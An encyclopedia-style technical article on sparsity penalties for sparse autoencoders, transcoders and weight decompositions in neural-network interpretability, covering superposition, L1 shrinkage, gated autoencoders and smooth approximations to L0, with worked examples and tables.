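# Sparsity penalties for learned feature decompositions in neural networks

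## What a sparse decomposition is and how it is measured

A sparsity penalty is a term in a training loss that pushes a model to use few of its parts on any one input. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use such penalties to train sparse decompositions, which rewrite a trained network's internal signals or weights as a sum of many learned parts. Each input should need only a few of these parts. Researchers want a single part to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script, since the network's own units often do not.

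*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output coordinate of one of the network's linear maps, and its activation as the value it takes on a given input. The activations of d neurons form a vector in a d-dimensional activation space. A language model produces such a vector at each layer for every token (a word or word fragment) it reads.

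Reading these vectors one neuron at a time works poorly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Superposition

One explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, and each feature has its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also appears slightly active, an effect called interference.

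*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were dense, the trained network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and the ReLU can filter out much of the small interference that remains.

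Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits on this arrangement for features that are either on or off. If the feature directions are suitably spread, a layer of the toy model's form with d neurons and n features can identify the active features with high probability, as long as their expected number is at most of order d/log n. This result covers typical combinations of features. If every combination has to work, their guarantee for the most evenly spread directions drops to order √d active features.

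The same paper uses colours to show why sparsity makes the problem solvable. It places red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), three directions 120° apart in a plane. Dark red, with red, green and blue amounts (1/3, 0, 0), then lands on the same point as salmon, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), so the coordinates alone can't distinguish them. If at most two of the three colours may be present at once, salmon is ruled out and the point can only mean dark red. However, the plane can then no longer represent salmon or white.

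It is less certain how far real networks follow this picture. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what generalises from their toy models, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite later work in which some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. However, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the network computes some things in ways the hypothesis doesn't describe.

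Bricken and colleagues also tried training the network itself to have sparse activations, but gave this up because cross-entropy loss can favour neurons that fire for more than one feature. Suppose a model has a single on–off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise spread its prediction evenly over three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the prediction is always split between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Squared error, the loss used to fit a decomposition after training, need not create this incentive.

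### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The method comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field modelled 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns. They minimised the squared error plus λ times a penalty on the weights. The learned patterns were localised, oriented edges, much like the stimuli that drive simple cells in the visual cortex, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. They tried three penalties, −exp(−x²), log(1 + x²) and |x|, with qualitatively similar results. The last is today's L1 penalty, and the first, up to a constant, is a smooth approximation to a count of the nonzero weights. Their 1997 follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined the case that superposition requires, in which the code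 is overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions.

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input to find its weights. An autoencoder instead learns an encoder, a fixed function that computes the code in one pass, and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. Around 2010, deep-learning researchers added sparsity penalties to autoencoders with more hidden units than inputs, which could otherwise learn simply to copy their input.

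The use of sparse autoencoders on language models grew quickly in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them on the Pythia models. They built on work by Yun and colleagues, who applied sparse dictionary learning to language models in 2021, and on a report by Sharkey and colleagues. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 parts, using 8 billion activation vectors. They preferred the autoencoder to classic dictionary learning partly because it scales to datasets of that size. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million hidden units on activations from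 GPT-4. A recent review, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), covers 138 studies.

### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active hidden units. Each hidden unit is a latent. The word "feature" is best kept for the concept that a latent may stand for, since training does not guarantee a match. For an activation vector x with d entries and an autoencoder with m latents, m usually much larger than d, the computation is

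$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_dec from x, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and adds a bias for each latent. The activation function σ, a ReLU in the early work, then sets negative values to zero, which gives the latent activations z. The decoder multiplies each decoder direction d_i, a column of W_dec, by its latent's activation and adds up the results.

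The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, S is the sparsity penalty, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The two most important measures of z for S are L0 and L1. L0 is the number of latents with non-zero activation, and researchers usually report its average over many inputs. A lower L0 means a sparser code. L1 is the sum of the absolute activations. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. both used L1 as the penalty.

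With an L1 penalty, training could lower the loss without making the latent activations sparser, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction halves L1 but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, following Bricken and colleagues, prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one.

### A forward pass by hand

The three colour directions can be used to build an autoencoder with two input dimensions and three latents. The decoder directions are red, green and blue as above, the encoder uses the same three vectors as its weights (Cunningham and colleagues tied the two in this way), and all biases are zero. The input is 3 parts red and 2 parts green, which is the point x = (2, √3), or about (2, 1.73).

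The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 2 for red, −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 for green and −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 for blue. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so z = (2, 0.5, 0). The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.75, 0.43). Two latents are active, so L0 is 2, and L1 is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The reconstruction differs from x by (0.25, 1.30), which gives a squared error of 0.0625 + 1.6875 = 1.75. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, the loss is 1.75 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.

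Other codes for the same input show what the penalty trades against.

| Code (red, green, blue) | How it arises | Reconstruction | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5, 0) | Encoder biases of 0 | (1.75, 0.43) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| (1.5, 0, 0) | Encoder biases of −0.5 | (1.5, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| (3, 2, 0) | The true mixture | (2, 1.73) | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| (4, 3, 1) | The true mixture plus 1 of each colour | (2, 1.73) | 3 | 8 | 0 |

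Adding equal amounts of all three colours does not move the point, so (3, 2, 0) and (4, 3, 1) have the same reconstruction error. Both L0 and L1 are lower for (3, 2, 0). Lowering the encoder biases to −0.5 sets green's activation to zero but increases the error. Under an L1 penalty with coefficient λ, this change lowers the total loss only when λ exceeds 1.5, because it raises the squared error by 1.5 and lowers L1 by 1.

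The encoder also fails to recover the true mixture, and more training would not fully fix this. To be exact for every two-colour mixture, the red latent would need one set of weights when red is mixed with green and another when it is mixed with blue, but a single linear map followed by a ReLU cannot provide both. Lamsiyah and colleagues note the same kind of gap in practice between a shared encoder and sparse coding solved separately for each input.

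### Why training cannot minimise L0 directly

L0 is the natural penalty if the goal is few active latents. However, it is hard to minimize with gradient descent, the standard training method, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

In the worked example, suppose the three encoder biases share one value b. The latents are then ReLU(2 + b), ReLU(0.5 + b) and ReLU(−2.5 + b). L0 equals 2 for every b above −0.5 and up to 2.5. It drops to 1 at b = −0.5 and to 0 at b = −2. Between these jumps L0 is constant, so its slope is zero and an L0 penalty contributes nothing to the update, however large λ is. At the jumps the slope does not exist. L1, in contrast, has a nonzero slope at b = 0, where lowering b by 0.01 lowers L1 by 0.02, so training can reduce an L1 penalty by lowering b.

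Finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard even when the decoder directions are known, as Bricken and colleagues point out, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. Checking every possible set is impractical, because the 4,096-latent dictionary they analysed most closely has about 7 × 10⁵³ sets of 20 active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use L0 to evaluate autoencoders and L1 to train them, although L1 also pushes the activations of active latents below their best values, an effect called shrinkage.

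A zero slope causes a second problem, dead latents. In the example, the blue latent outputs zero and would still do so after a small change to its encoder weights, so it gets no gradient from this input. A latent that outputs zero on practically every input stops learning. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term in which dead latents help to model the remaining error. With these changes, 7% of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues had earlier used periodic resets, which changed dead latents to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

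### Measures of reconstruction

L0 means little without a measure of what the sparse code loses. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared error over many inputs. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. Explained variance is one minus that ratio:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

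Here x̄ is the mean activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. Olshausen and Field's 10% error corresponds to an explained variance of 0.9.

These measures treat an error in every direction alike, while the network may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also run the language model with x̂ in place of x and look at its predictions. One such measure is the rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after the substitution:

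$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where p(t) is the original probability of token t and q(t) the probability after substitution. The two can disagree. A reconstruction may change many predictions, some for the better and some for the worse, and leave the average cross-entropy almost where it was. KL divergence registers every such change.

Many papers convert the cross-entropy figure into a percentage called loss recovered. It is 100% if the substitution does no harm and 0% if it does as much harm as replacing the activations with zeros. High percentages can be misleading because zeroing the activations does so much harm. The largest autoencoder of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but substituting its reconstruction into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

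A good score on both sparsity and reconstruction does not show that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide autoencoder gives every possible activation vector its own latent. It reconstructs each vector perfectly with one latent active but reveals no structure. Lamsiyah and colleagues also treat recovering a network's true features as a separate question from reconstruction that needs its own tests.

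### Transcoders and weight decompositions

Transcoders and weight decompositions use the same kind of penalty as sparse autoencoders, but on different targets. A transcoder has the same sparse hidden layer but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it approximates what the layer computes. Its error is the distance between its prediction and the true output. Weight decompositions split a weight matrix into a sum of many rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, and penalise the number of subcomponents that the network needs on a given input. A second model estimates this number by predicting a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent.

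## The L1 penalty and why it shrinks activations

An L1 penalty causes shrinkage because the slope that lets gradient descent reduce the penalty also acts on latents that should be active. Some papers, such as *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), call this effect feature suppression.

### The best activation for a single latent

Suppose an input lies a distance a along one decoder direction of length one, and a single latent with activation f ≥ 0 has to reconstruct it. With an L1 penalty the loss is

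$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Its slope in f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If a is λ/2 or less, the loss already rises from f = 0 onwards, so the best activation is zero. Together the two cases give

$$f_{\text{L1}} = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it with a = 1 and λ = 1, where the best activation is 1/2. Setting f = 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly but carry a penalty of 1, while f = 1/2 has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.75.

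An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss if the latent is active, whatever the size of f. The loss for an active latent is lowest at f = a, where it equals λ, and the loss for an inactive latent is a². The solution is therefore f = a when a² exceeds λ and f = 0 otherwise, which is called hard thresholding. The table compares the two penalties at λ = 0.25.

| Input a | f under L1 | Squared error under L1 | f under L0 | Squared error under L0 |
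|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.016 | 1 | 0 |

L1 keeps the weak latent that L0 removes, and it reduces both activations by 0.125, which is 31% of the weak activation and 12.5% of the strong one.

The same λ sets a different cutoff under each penalty. Here L1 removes latents below λ/2 = 0.125 and L0 removes those below √λ = 0.5. L1 also subtracts its cutoff from every surviving activation, so raising λ to 1 to remove everything below 0.5 would reduce the activation of 1 to 0.5.

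Papers also scale λ differently. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with the result that the learned activation is g − cd/2, where g is the true activation, c is the L1 coefficient and d is the dimension of the input. The factor d appears when the loss averages the squared error over dimensions instead of summing it, which makes the same coefficient d times stronger relative to the error.

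With several active latents, the amount of shrinkage also depends on the angles between their decoder directions. In the colour example of the previous section, the true mixture was 3 parts red and 2 parts green, and the two directions were 120° apart. With λ = 0.1, the code with the lowest loss is (2.9, 1.9, 0). Each activation falls by λ, twice the single-latent amount, because the errors in red and green partly cancel, so shrinking both adds less reconstruction error.

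### The dilemma for a ReLU encoder

A ReLU with a negative bias computes the soft-thresholding rule exactly, since ReLU(a − λ/2) is the formula above. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) describes this equivalence and calls the ReLU with a bias a one-sided shrink function. An encoder can therefore produce the shrunken activations that result from an L1 penalty just by lowering its biases.

Even without a penalty, lowering the bias removes false activations, which come from interference between features, but takes the same amount off every true activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues work through a toy case in which a feature is present on half of all inputs. The encoder receives the input's projection onto the feature's direction, which is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU latent with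 cutoff t and scale m outputs m times the amount by which the projection exceeds t.

With a cutoff of t = 0 and a scale of m = 1, true activations have the right size, but the latent also fires on half of the inputs without the feature. Raising the cutoff to 1 reduces false activations to about 16% of those inputs. It also lowers the average true activation from 2 to about 1, because the latent subtracts the cutoff from the projection. Doubling the scale restores the average but also doubles the spread, so a projection of 1.5 becomes 1 and one of 2.5 becomes 3.

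The JumpReLU activation function avoids this problem by separating the cutoff from the point where measurement starts. It outputs zero below a threshold and its input unchanged above it. With a threshold of 1, it has the same 16% of false activations but passes true ones at full size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that they did not test this toy case empirically.

They also suspect that L1 does little to discourage small false activations. An activation of 0.01 adds only a hundredth as much to an L1 penalty as an activation of 1, although both add equally to L0, the count of active latents. Autoencoders trained with L1 do tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction.

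### How researchers measured shrinkage

If a penalty has pushed activations down, raising them should improve the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues tested this by running the encoder to find which latents were active, then optimising only those latents' values to minimise the squared error. They kept the decoder fixed and the activations non-negative. They ran the test on ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty and on TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest activations on each input and need no sparsity penalty. The new activations were larger on average in the ReLU autoencoders, while the changes in the TopK autoencoders were smaller and had no consistent direction.

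Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that compressed 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions. Each autoencoder had 128 latents, of which about 4 were active on an input. Optimising the values for 5,000 held-out activation vectors gave these results:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Mean change in active latents | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
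| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The evidence for shrinkage is that this procedure raised the L1 activations on average but not the TopK activations. A lower error is not enough to show shrinkage, because the error also fell a great deal for TopK. An encoder that computes its code in one pass rarely finds the best values for its active latents, with or without a penalty. Bal points out that shrinkage matters for any use that ranks latents by activation, compares their strength across inputs or raises an alarm above a set level.

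Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage through the size of the whole reconstruction. Their relative reconstruction bias γ is the number by which one should divide all reconstructions to make the squared error as small as possible:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'}\; \mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\hat{x}}{\gamma'} - x\right\|_2^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

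An autoencoder with no bias of this kind has γ = 1, and shrinkage gives a value below 1. In the single-latent example with a = 1 and f = 1/2, γ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x would overstate shrinkage, because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input on average even when γ = 1. For instance, if the mean squared error is 10% of the input's mean squared length, a reconstruction with γ = 1 has 90% of the input's mean squared length.

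The paper reports γ for autoencoders trained on Gemma-7B, an open-weight language model from Google. The table below pairs L1 autoencoders with gated ones at similar L0, all from layer 20. The gated architecture is the paper's proposed remedy. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, and the residual stream is the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

| Activations | L0, L1 autoencoder | γ, L1 autoencoder | L0, gated | γ, gated |
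|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 10.4 | 0.773 | 10.0 | 1.003 |
| Residual stream | 16.0 | 0.810 | 15.6 | 0.997 |
| Residual stream | 27.8 | 0.879 | 28.0 | 0.997 |
| MLP output | 24.5 | 0.869 | 24.4 | 1.004 |
| Attention output | 10.8 | 0.715 | 10.1 | 0.997 |
| Attention output | 25.1 | 0.786 | 22.8 | 1.009 |

Shrinkage is worse at lower L0, as the formula predicts, since a sparser code needs a larger λ. At an L0 of 10.4, the residual-stream reconstructions would have to be 29% larger to minimise the error.

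The amount of shrinkage varies across the network. In Pythia-2.8B, two L1 autoencoders with an L0 of about 16 had γ = 0.966 on the residual stream at layer 4 and 0.780 on attention outputs at layer 12. One L1 autoencoder on Gemma-7B's residual stream instead produced reconstructions that were far too large (γ = 2.179), but fewer than 10% of its latents were still alive. Gated autoencoders usually have γ near 1, but one at layer 6 had γ = 2.56 with 85% of its latents alive.

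### Fine-tuning without the penalty

Wright and Sharkey proposed in 2024 to train with L1 as usual and then correct the activations in a second stage that has no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues describe this stage as learning one scaling factor per latent. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses a version that also retrains the decoder, minimising only the squared error and keeping the encoder weights fixed.

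Keeping the encoder fixed preserves the sparsity, because each input still activates the same latents. If the second stage also trained the encoder, more latents could become active, because nothing in that stage's loss would penalize this. However, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that biases L1 has already built into the encoder will survive the fine-tuning.

A scaling factor also corrects imperfectly for a subtraction. In the earlier table, L1 reduced activations of 0.4 and 1 to 0.275 and 0.875. If both inputs are equally common, the best single factor is 1.17, which turns them into 0.32 and 1.02. The weak activation is still too small and the strong one is now slightly too large. Adding a constant to each active latent would fix both, but raising a ReLU encoder's bias to do this would also activate the latent on more inputs.

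Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a fuller correction on a frozen L1 autoencoder trained on a one-layer language model. They learned both a scale and a shift for each latent's activations, without changing which latents were active. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in loss recovered between the L1 autoencoder and a gated one of the same width. Gao and colleagues similarly found that optimising the values of active latents closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK autoencoders.

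Both results suggest that L1 training also harms the choice of latents or the directions they learn. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also kept the trained decoders but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, an iterative search for a good sparse code. With the search limited to 10 active latents, decoders trained with a weak penalty (L0 of about 100) performed better than those trained with a strong one (L0 of about 10). A strong L1 penalty therefore seems to produce worse decoder directions, even for very sparse codes. The researchers caution that the many weak activations of L1 autoencoders inflate their L0, which may explain part of this result.

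### The gated sparse autoencoder

In a standard autoencoder, the encoder's output determines both which latents are active and how large their activations are. Only the choice of active latents needs a sparsity penalty. The gated sparse autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes the two separately and applies L1 only to that choice.

For each latent, the encoder computes a gate value π and a magnitude:

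$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor of f̃ is 1 for latents with a positive gate value and 0 for the others. The operator ⊙ multiplies the two factors latent by latent, so each latent outputs its magnitude if its gate value is positive and zero otherwise.

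The gate and the magnitude share one direction per latent, because two full weight matrices would double the size of the encoder. The magnitude weights are the gate weights times a learned positive factor, exp(r_mag), so each latent needs only two more parameters than in a standard autoencoder. With shared directions, the gated encoder is equivalent to a single linear layer followed by a JumpReLU.

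The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}(\tilde{f}(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\pi(x))\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi(x)))\|_2^2$$

Here x̂_frozen is the decoder with its parameters treated as constants, so the third term cannot change them. Apart from the offset b_dec that the encoder subtracts from its input, the terms train these parameters:

| Term | What it encourages | Parameters it trains |
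|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Accurate magnitudes and decoder directions | W_dec, b_dec, r_mag, b_mag, and W_gate through the shared directions |
| L1 penalty on positive gate values | Few open gates | W_gate, b_gate |
| Auxiliary reconstruction error | Open gates for latents that the reconstruction needs | W_gate, b_gate |

The penalty acts on the gate values because the on–off decision is a step function, which has no useful gradient. For the same reason, the reconstruction error can't train b_gate. Without the auxiliary term, only the L1 penalty would act on that bias, and it would push the gates towards closing.

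The second and third terms together are the ordinary L1 loss applied to the gate values with a fixed decoder. The gate values therefore shrink, but the output uses only their sign. With a = 1 and λ = 1, the gate value settles at 1/2. Since this is positive, the gate is open and the magnitude path can output 1.

The ablations support this explanation. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the auxiliary term train the decoder too, performance fell, as one would expect if L1 also harms decoder directions. Removing r_mag reduced performance slightly. Giving the gate and the magnitude separate directions added parameters but didn't improve performance.

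A training step needs 50% more computation because the decoder runs twice. Total training time usually increases by much less, since much of it goes into producing or loading the language model's activations.

Removing shrinkage did not clearly make latents easier to interpret. In a mostly blinded comparison, raters scored 342 latents from gated and L1 autoencoders as 0 (uninterpretable), 1 (maybe interpretable) or 2 (interpretable). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The evidence for the gated design is therefore mainly about reconstruction.

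### What L1 still offers

Bal describes L1 as the classical convex relaxation of the L0 problem. For a fixed decoder, the L1 loss is a convex function of the code, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, as it can with an L0 penalty. For a = 0.4 and λ = 0.25, the single-latent L0 loss is 0.16 at f = 0 and 0.25 at f = 0.4. Gradient descent from any positive activation moves towards 0.4, the worse of the two, because the L0 term has zero slope there. Under L1 it reaches 0.275 from any starting point. This guarantee does not extend to training a whole autoencoder, which changes the encoder and decoder together.

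L1 also gives every active latent a gradient of constant size, and it needs no approximation for the step between off and on. The gated autoencoder still relies on this property to train its gates. However, its output jumps when a gate opens, unlike the output of a standard ReLU autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that such jumps cause problems for integrated gradients, which attributes a model's output to its parts by summing gradients along a path.

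L1 was still in use in 2026, at least as a comparison method. Bal, an independent researcher, trained L1 autoencoders on a toy model at four values of λ to compare them with TopK. This single study is weak evidence about how often other groups still choose L1 for new autoencoders.

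## Smooth approximations to the count of active latents

L1 shrinks strong activations because its slope is the same at every size. Researchers can reduce this shrinkage by separating the gate from the magnitude or by changing the shape of the penalty. A penalty that rises steeply near zero and then flattens out resembles the count of active latents but still has a slope that gradient descent can follow.

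The single-latent example shows why the slope matters. If the penalty is S(f), the loss is (a − f)² + λS(f), and at the best positive activation

$$a - f = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,S'(f)$$

The left side is the shrinkage. For L1, S′ = 1 everywhere, so the shrinkage is λ/2, as in the previous section. If S′ is close to zero at large f, strong activations keep almost their full size.

### The main formulas

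The Lp penalty is the sum of f^p over the latents, with p between 0 and 1. At p = 1 it is L1. As p approaches 0, f^p approaches 1 for every positive f and stays at 0 for f = 0, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, also take the p-th root of the sum, which does not change how codes rank.

The tanh penalty is the sum of tanh(c·f) over the latents, and it approaches the number of active latents as c grows. Because no latent can add more than 1, Hurley and Rickard consider tanh a better model of L0 than Lp. The constant c determines how large an activation must be to count almost fully. With c = 4, a latent's penalty reaches 0.9 at f = 0.37. If all activations were ten times larger, c would have to be ten times smaller to have the same effect, whereas an Lp penalty would only need a different λ.

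There are two common logarithmic penalties. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, studied log(1 + f/ε), scaled to equal 1 at f = 1:

$$S(f) = \frac{\log(1 + f/\varepsilon)}{\log(1 + 1/\varepsilon)}$$

This log-sum penalty becomes the count as ε approaches 0. The other penalty, log(1 + f²), is one of three that Olshausen and Field tried in sparse coding. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) call it the Student-t penalty, after the probability distribution whose negative logarithm has this form. It has no parameter that turns it into a count, but if we replace f with f/ε and divide by log(1 + 1/ε²), it also becomes the count as ε approaches 0.

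The sum of f/(f + ε) over all latents also approaches the count of active latents as ε approaches 0. *A Novel Two-Parameter Penalty* (2026) connects this fraction to the Lp family through the formula (a + 1)f^p/(a + f^p). Setting p = 1 gives the fraction with ε = a, up to a constant factor, and the formula approaches the Lp penalty f^p as a approaches infinity.

| Penalty | Value at f = 0.1 | at 1 | at 3 | Slope at f = 0.1 | at 1 | at 3 |
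|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f (L1) | 0.10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f^0.5 | 0.32 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| tanh(4f) | 0.38 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 3.42 | 0.005 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Log-sum, ε = 0.1 | 0.29 | 1 | 1.43 | 2.09 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| f/(f + 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 2.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| log(1 + f²) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 |

All of these slopes are positive at f = 3, although the slope of tanh is negligible. Some penalties from statistics become exactly flat. *Convergence of the Safeguarded Augmented Lagrangian Method under the Polyak-Lojasiewicz constraint qualification* (2026) sets out three conditions for an approximation to the count. It must approach the count as a parameter δ shrinks, be concave and non-decreasing for positive values, and equal 1 from δ onwards. One example is the minimax concave penalty, which for δ = 1 is 2f − f² up to f = 1 and constant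 after that. This penalty does not shrink a latent whose best activation is above 1.

### Strong, weak and trapped activations

With λ = 0.25 and a = 1, the best activation is 0.875 under L1, 0.935 under f^0.5, 0.950 under the log-sum penalty and 0.999 under tanh(4f). Compared with L1, the square root removes about half of the shrinkage and tanh removes almost all of it.

A penalty's slope near zero matters for weak activations. At a = 0.3, L1 shrinks the activation to 0.175, while the square root, tanh, log-sum and fraction penalties all have their lowest loss at f = 0, as L0 does. Gradient descent can reach f = 0 under tanh(4f), unlike under L0, because the loss rises steadily between f = 0 and f = 0.3.

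However, a steep slope can push a useful latent to zero. A small activation grows only if the pull from the reconstruction error exceeds the push from the penalty, which requires a > λS′(0)/2. Suppose a = 0.8 and λ = 0.25. The loss is 0.64 with the latent off and about 0.25 with it fully on, so the latent should be active. The condition holds for tanh(4f), where S′(0) = 4. It fails for tanh(8f), which is closer to a count but has S′(0) = 8, so gradient descent drives any activation below about 0.07 to zero. The slope of f^0.5 is infinite at zero, which makes zero a local minimum for every a, but in this example only activations below about 0.006 shrink to zero.

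A latent is dead if it stays at zero on almost every input. The L1 penalty already causes some dead latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) attribute a cluster of very rarely active latents to this penalty, which suppresses latents before they learn a useful direction.

The slope of log(1 + f²) is zero at f = 0, so this penalty has the opposite weakness. Near zero it behaves like f², which shrinks small activations proportionally but does not set them to zero. With λ = 0.25, an input at a = 0.1 gets an activation of 0.08, whereas L1 sets it to zero. A ReLU encoder can still produce exact zeros through its biases, but this penalty provides little gradient toward them. It also shrinks strong activations about as much as L1 does, to 0.876 at a = 1.

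### One latent or two

The shape of the penalty also affects whether several latents activate where one would be enough. Suppose an input of size 1 lies along a direction that two latents share. One latent with activation 1 and two with activation 0.5 reconstruct the input equally well, so only the penalty distinguishes the two solutions.

| Penalty | One latent at 1 | Two latents at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
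| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| f^0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| tanh(4f) | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| Log-sum, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 1.49 |
| f² (p = 2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| log(1 + f²) | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The L1 penalty is the same for one latent with an activation of 1 as for two latents whose activations sum to 1. The square root, tanh and log-sum penalties are lower for the single latent because they are concave, so they increase more over the first part of an activation than over the rest. If the two activations are 0.9 and 0.1, the slope of f^0.5 is 0.53 for the stronger latent and 1.58 for the weaker one, so gradient descent tends to remove the weaker one. With f^2, the slope is steeper for the stronger latent, so training evens out the two activations.

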